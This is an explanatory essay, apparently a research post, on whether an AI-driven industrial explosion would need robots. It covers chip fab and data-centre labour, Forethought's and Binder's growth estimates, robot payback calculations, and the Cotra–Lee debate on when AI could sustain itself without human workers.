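In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance at more than 50%, replied that companies seem close to automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate after that, and current weaknesses, such as needing so much data, to disappear fairly quickly. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats those weaknesses as permanent, but it assumes that automated researchers could overcome them with the chips they had, which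 Erdil doubts.

However, the supply of chips probably won't stay fixed for long. If full automation takes until 2040, people will have more than a decade to build chip factories in the ordinary way, so at least some of the extra compute for AI progress will come without robots. Forethought also considers it fairly plausible that software will improve very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow down, with explosions driven by better chips, or by more of them, following later. In that case, AI could become much better than people at research without robots, but still need either robots or a great many human builders to go much further.

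## Robots that would build chips, factories and more robots

If AI systems had made all the improvements possible on existing chips, further progress would depend on building more chips, data centres and power stations. Robots would then be necessary only if people couldn't build enough of them or build them fast enough.

### How people build and run chip factories

In an article for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska describes how a chip factory, or fab, is built. Builders put up and enclose the shell, electricians and pipefitters fit it out, and then specialists install and connect the chipmaking machines. A large project can have around 10,000 workers on site each day, and many need unusual skills. A welder in a cleanroom, for example, also has to know how to avoid contaminating it. Yue considers skilled labour the biggest constraint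 on the current boom, ahead of money and technology.

Running a fab takes fewer people than building one. In August 2023, 12,000 workers were on the site of TSMC's new fabs in Arizona, according to the Taipei Times (2023). TSMC expects the first three fabs there to employ 6,000 people directly.

In a fab, machines carry the wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, written by an engineer at a less advanced fab, describes how software sends each batch to the next machine, checks tens of thousands of settings and adjusts each step using measurements from the one before. The machines that move the wafers count as robots, and nobody could make modern chips in quantity by hand, so in a modest sense AI already depends on robots.

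People are still needed when something breaks. In one of the engineer's examples, someone takes apart a faulty lift mechanism, finds and replaces the part that sticks, and reassembles the mechanism. Unplanned repairs take up 40 to 70% of maintenance time at older fabs, according to a McKinsey finding cited in Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* quotes Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung, as saying that fitting a rubber O-ring or driving a screw was still a significant challenge for robot hands, though the hands have improved since then.

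Some machines avoid the problem by doing one job. Plant Services also describes Dextro, a robot that tightens bolts on chipmaking equipment to an exact specification and cleans its chambers without taking them apart. A person cleaning a chamber would need breathing equipment.

### Data centres and the limits in 2026

Data centres employ few people once they open, but building them takes many. The economics firm Chmura cites an estimate of 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at the peak of a project. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would need 700 to 2,000 workers at its peak.

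Demand for these workers has pushed up their pay. Fortune (2025) reported that construction workers on the hiring platform Skillit averaged $39.33 an hour on data centres and $29.80 on other projects. In a 2026 survey described in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 58% of American construction firms said data centres were increasing competition for workers. The think tank CSIS estimates in *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* that the country will need 140,000 electricians, welders and other construction workers for AI by 2030, and that apprenticeships would have to expand by half.

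The main limit, though, is electric power rather than labour, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*. New projects are short of substations, transformers, transmission lines and grid connections, and sometimes of generating capacity. Chip supply is under pressure too. In July 2026 TSMC announced several more fabs, along with more plants for advanced packaging, which joins finished chips into a working unit.

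Robots would relieve only some of these limits. A robot electrician can't speed up a grid connection that is waiting for approval. Robots could help make more transformers, but somebody would first have to expand the transformer factories. So a company that acquired perfect robots tomorrow would still wait quite a while for electricity.

### Whether chip research needs robots

Better chips are an alternative to more chips, and Forethought noted that hardware research involves physical experiments. Many of these experiments already run on the fab's ordinary machinery. The engineer who wrote *Semiconductor Fabs III* explains how someone tests a change to one step:

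1. An engineer specifies the settings to try.
2. The system divides a batch of 25 wafers into smaller groups.
3. Each group goes through the step with different settings, and one group normally keeps the old settings for comparison.
4. The groups rejoin and continue along the line.
5. Electrical tests show whether the change helped, and the engineer asks for approval to apply it to every wafer.

An AI system could do the engineer's part through the same software. It would need technicians to keep the machines running, but not a humanoid robot. Faster manual work wouldn't shorten the wait much, since the results of a chip's final test take weeks to come back.

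Research that needs a new material or a new kind of machine is a harder case, because somebody has to build and modify the apparatus. As with other laboratory work, robots might speed this up, but technicians can do it without them.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how physical production might accelerate once AI could do all the intellectual work. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost immediately but would need years to build millions of robots. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and each stage is more speculative than the one before.

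In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could give them advice as they worked, while other AI systems planned the whole factory. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The estimate comes from multiplying three factors:

- about 2 for better individual work, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average;
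- about 3 for better management, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm;
- about 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

These multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. The factor for management looks too high, since top firms also have better equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Damon Binder uses a much smaller figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. A factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and only about a third of the variation between factories comes from things AI could plausibly replace, such as good management. That suggests a factor closer to 1.2. The factor for extra workers is also doubtful, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide. If it were 1.3, the total would be about 3 instead of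 10.

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more of themselves. A network of factories could make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. As long as the network could reproduce all of its machines, no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots would double about once a year at first.

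The first calculation compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this estimate to a year or less because robot factories could run day and night and AI management might make them two to four times as productive.

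The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid could earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because new factories would also be needed, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. It then halves the figure, assuming AI makes the engineering and management nearly free.

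The estimate depends as much on the adjustments as on the data. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but an appendix concludes that it would probably be a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years.

### How growth could accelerate

Robots would also get cheaper to make as factories gained experience. Forethought guessed from other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each. Those three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total approaches six years as we add more doublings, so this is a singularity in the mathematical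 sense. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

Toby Ord's point about generation time applies at least as much to factories as to software. Concrete takes time to set, for example, and engineers at a new fab need time to learn to make chips with few defects.

Forethought's third stage, nanotechnology, is meant to get around this by making the machines very small. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. A pair of fruit flies can have about 200 adult offspring in eight days, so the population doubles roughly once a day. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Forethought therefore thinks the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

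The flies do show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast. But they make only more flies, from food that other organisms produced, whereas useful machines would have to make things like chips and power stations. Nobody knows how to build tiny machines that could do this.

Forethought also checked whether growth could get that fast before the Earth ran out of energy. 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as people, about a billion times the number made by 2025. Extrapolating the fall in costs to that many robots gives a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the most optimistic one. No factory could reproduce in less than a second, so the extrapolation can't be reliable over such a long range.

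### Binder's calculation from 402 industries

Binder estimates in more detail how fast an automated economy could grow. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. They show, for example, how much electricity aluminium smelters use and how much aluminium aircraft makers use. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder uses these tables to model an economy in which robots and computers replace all the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

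The method comes from John von Neumann, the mathematician who spoke of a singularity in the 1950s. In simplified form, the fastest steady growth satisfies:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up.
- *D* gives the equipment and buildings needed to replace those that wear out.
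- *B* gives the total stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate, and output doubles in about 0.69/*g* years.

This example uses invented numbers for an economy with only one product. Each $100 of yearly output requires a stock of equipment worth $70, and uses up $40 of materials and $10 of replacement equipment. If all of the remaining $50 pays for new equipment, *g* is 50/70, or 0.71, and output doubles in about a year. If people consume $45 of that $50, *g* is only 0.07 and doubling takes nearly ten years.

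Today's economy resembles the second case. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. In Binder's scenario, robots do that work, so a shortage of workers no longer limits how many factories are useful.

The main assumption is that AI and robots can do every job involved in production. Binder otherwise tries to be conservative by keeping the production methods of 2017 and allowing no new technology beyond what automation requires. The results vary quite a lot with how hard the factories work and how much people consume:

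| Scenario | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run as they would in a national emergency | 1.2 years |
| Factories never stop | 9 months |
| Emergency operation, with some output going to consumption | 2.2 years |
| Emergency operation, with production redesigned for robots | 4 to 8 months |

The first three figures come from *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, Binder's technical account, and allow for construction delays and poorer ores. The last comes from Part 3 and assumes, among other things, that companies stop building offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Without fossil fuels, growth would be slower, and at today's production costs each doubling would take closer to two years than one.

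### Getting from today's economy to that one

Annual doubling wouldn't begin at once, because today's economy produces a lot of restaurant meals and haircuts but relatively few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change while keeping consumption at its current level. Machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes 4.3 years to double at today's operating hours, or 2.4 years if equipment runs day and night. The second doubling takes less than two years in both cases. With realistic construction delays and some growth in consumption, Binder expects the first doubling of energy to take four or five years.

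This matters for AI because data centres are already short of electricity. AI could design a better power station in an afternoon, but the station might not supply electricity for years.

The model may also miss a bottleneck in advanced chips. A reader of Part 1 objected that they might be very hard to scale up quickly. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, so companies could spend much more on them without slowing overall growth. But Binder conceded that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. This gap is serious for questions about self-improving AI, because an economy could double its steel and machinery every year while its supply of AI chips grew much more slowly.

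Binder has a good answer to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places, or can retrain and move, which would take time.

Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation makes it hard to argue that growth must stay slow after full automation but doesn't cover when full automation will come or whether governments will allow it.

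### When a robot pays for itself

Binder also gives an example of why investors might build robots quickly. If a robot costs $30,000, replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works 24 hours a day, it does $720 worth of work a day and repays its cost in about six weeks.

The answer depends heavily on how well the robot works. In the table, the price is $30,000 throughout, and labour is worth $30 an hour in every row except the second.

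| How the robot performs | Average earnings per day | Time to repay its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Works 24 hours a day at human speed | $720 | 6 weeks |
| The same, replacing data-centre builders at $39.33 an hour | $944 | 4.5 weeks |
| Works 8 hours a day at human speed | $240 | 18 weeks |
| Works 24 hours a day at a fifth of human speed | $144 | 30 weeks |
| Works for a week, then spends a week in repair at $2,000 a time | $217 | 20 weeks |
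| The same, with repairs at $5,000 a time | $3 | 29 years |

A slow robot, or one that works only a day shift, is still an excellent investment if it lasts a few years. Repairs are a bigger financial risk, because they can cost nearly as much as the robot earns. The six-week figure does not include them.

It also leaves out the computer that controls the robot. Binder estimates elsewhere that a $425,000 share of a data centre could replace over a hundred workers, which would make computing very cheap per worker. But that figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If controlling robots took 100 times as much computing, the same hardware would replace only about one worker and take several years to pay for itself.

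Wages could change too. Once there were millions of robots, their work would no longer be worth $30 an hour, so later robots would have a longer payback time. The example is therefore a good reason to expect a rush of early investment, but a poor measure of how fast robots could multiply afterwards.

### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Lee, discusses a much more demanding milestone, self-sufficient AI. Cotra, who works at METR, defines this as AI with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep increasing its own population without any human labour. Such AI systems would maintain and expand themselves even if a plague killed everyone. An industrial explosion could begin well before this, with people still doing some of the work.

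Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's forecast draws on experience with simpler robots. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, apparently because of reliability, maintenance and thin profits. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. These examples are good evidence that useful robots can spread slowly when people run the companies, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does the engineering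 and investors expect to recover their money in months.

Durability is one of Lee's main concerns. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in its elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth having. The calculations above support this, at least when repairs are expensive. Robots could eventually repair other robots, but then a larger share would be doing repairs instead of building anything new.

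Cotra, like Binder, suspects that humanoids' main limitation is their "brains" rather than their bodies. Lee thinks the hardware also falls short, particularly the hands, but concedes that plenty of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

They also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because they would have lost what thousands of workers knew, such as which setting prevents a particular fault in a particular machine. TSMC's experience in Arizona fits this. The company said it needed to send more than 1,000 skilled workers from Taiwan to finish its first fab there, and about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had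 come from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies*. American unions disputed that local workers lacked the skills, so the transfers aren't clear evidence that the know-how was missing.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that more capable AI could also work things out by trial and error. This reply is more convincing for fabs than for obscure suppliers, whose work nobody has much reason to record. Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than what would probably happen, since the experts won't vanish overnight and AI could learn from them while they worked.

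Lee and Cotra are closer on scale than their forecasts suggest. If manufacturers make 10,000 useful humanoids this year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee expects getting from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years, which is about the same pace. Cotra thinks millions of robots could sustain a reasonably large AI population, so ten years might be enough. They mainly disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough for this growth to begin now.

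### Routes without humanoids

Humanoid robots may not be the main way to automate this work. Binder expects an automated economy to rely on arms fixed to factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms mounted on wheeled bases. Builders can also make large sections of a fab in a factory, where automation is easier than on a crowded site, and deliver them nearly complete. Kajima's machines at Naruse Dam and Dextro's work on chipmaking equipment are early examples of automation that doesn't need humanoid robots.

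Lee thinks specialised machines will do 95 to 99% of many jobs, while people bring parts to the machines, unload them and repair them. Lee would therefore treat a lack of progress on humanoid robots as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra thinks a robot's shape matters less and would look at how much of the AI supply chain machines had taken over, however they did it.

Cotra also thinks AI might skip conventional robots. A superintelligent system in a data centre could direct people and existing laboratory robots to develop small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades. This route would need some physical labour at the start, but not millions of robots. It is also the least certain route, because it depends on technology that may not be possible.

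### How long people could do the work

People directed by AI are the most realistic substitute for robots in the short run. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a competitive cost. These workers wouldn't need years of training for every job, since the AI would supply much of the knowledge. Companies are already trying to shorten training. Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor* contrasts a four-week course from Meta with the four-year apprenticeships that unions prefer. But instructions from an AI can't give someone steady hands, and a mistake with high-voltage equipment can be fatal.

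The number of workers isn't an immediate obstacle. If each large fab needed 10,000 builders, building a hundred fabs at once would take a million people. That is a small share of the world's workers, though it would be a huge number of specialists such as cleanroom welders.

Exponential growth would eventually use up the supply of human labor. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people now build everything AI depends on, including the suppliers' factories. If that workforce grew to 20 million and AI direction made each person three times as productive, output could rise 60-fold, which is almost six doublings. If output doubled every year, people could keep up for about six years. Making them six times as productive instead of three would add only one year. If doubling took two years, because of slow construction or a shortage of electricity, the same workers could keep up for about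 twice as long.

Robots wouldn't have to replace everyone at that point. If machines did 99% of the work, the remaining people could support a hundred times as much production as they could alone. Cotra thinks an AI population sustained by millions of robots could plausibly need only thousands of people. Lee expects it to need far more people, because the tasks machines can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

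Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. This count would be more useful than another forecast of humanoid sales because it would show how much of the work machines had taken over.
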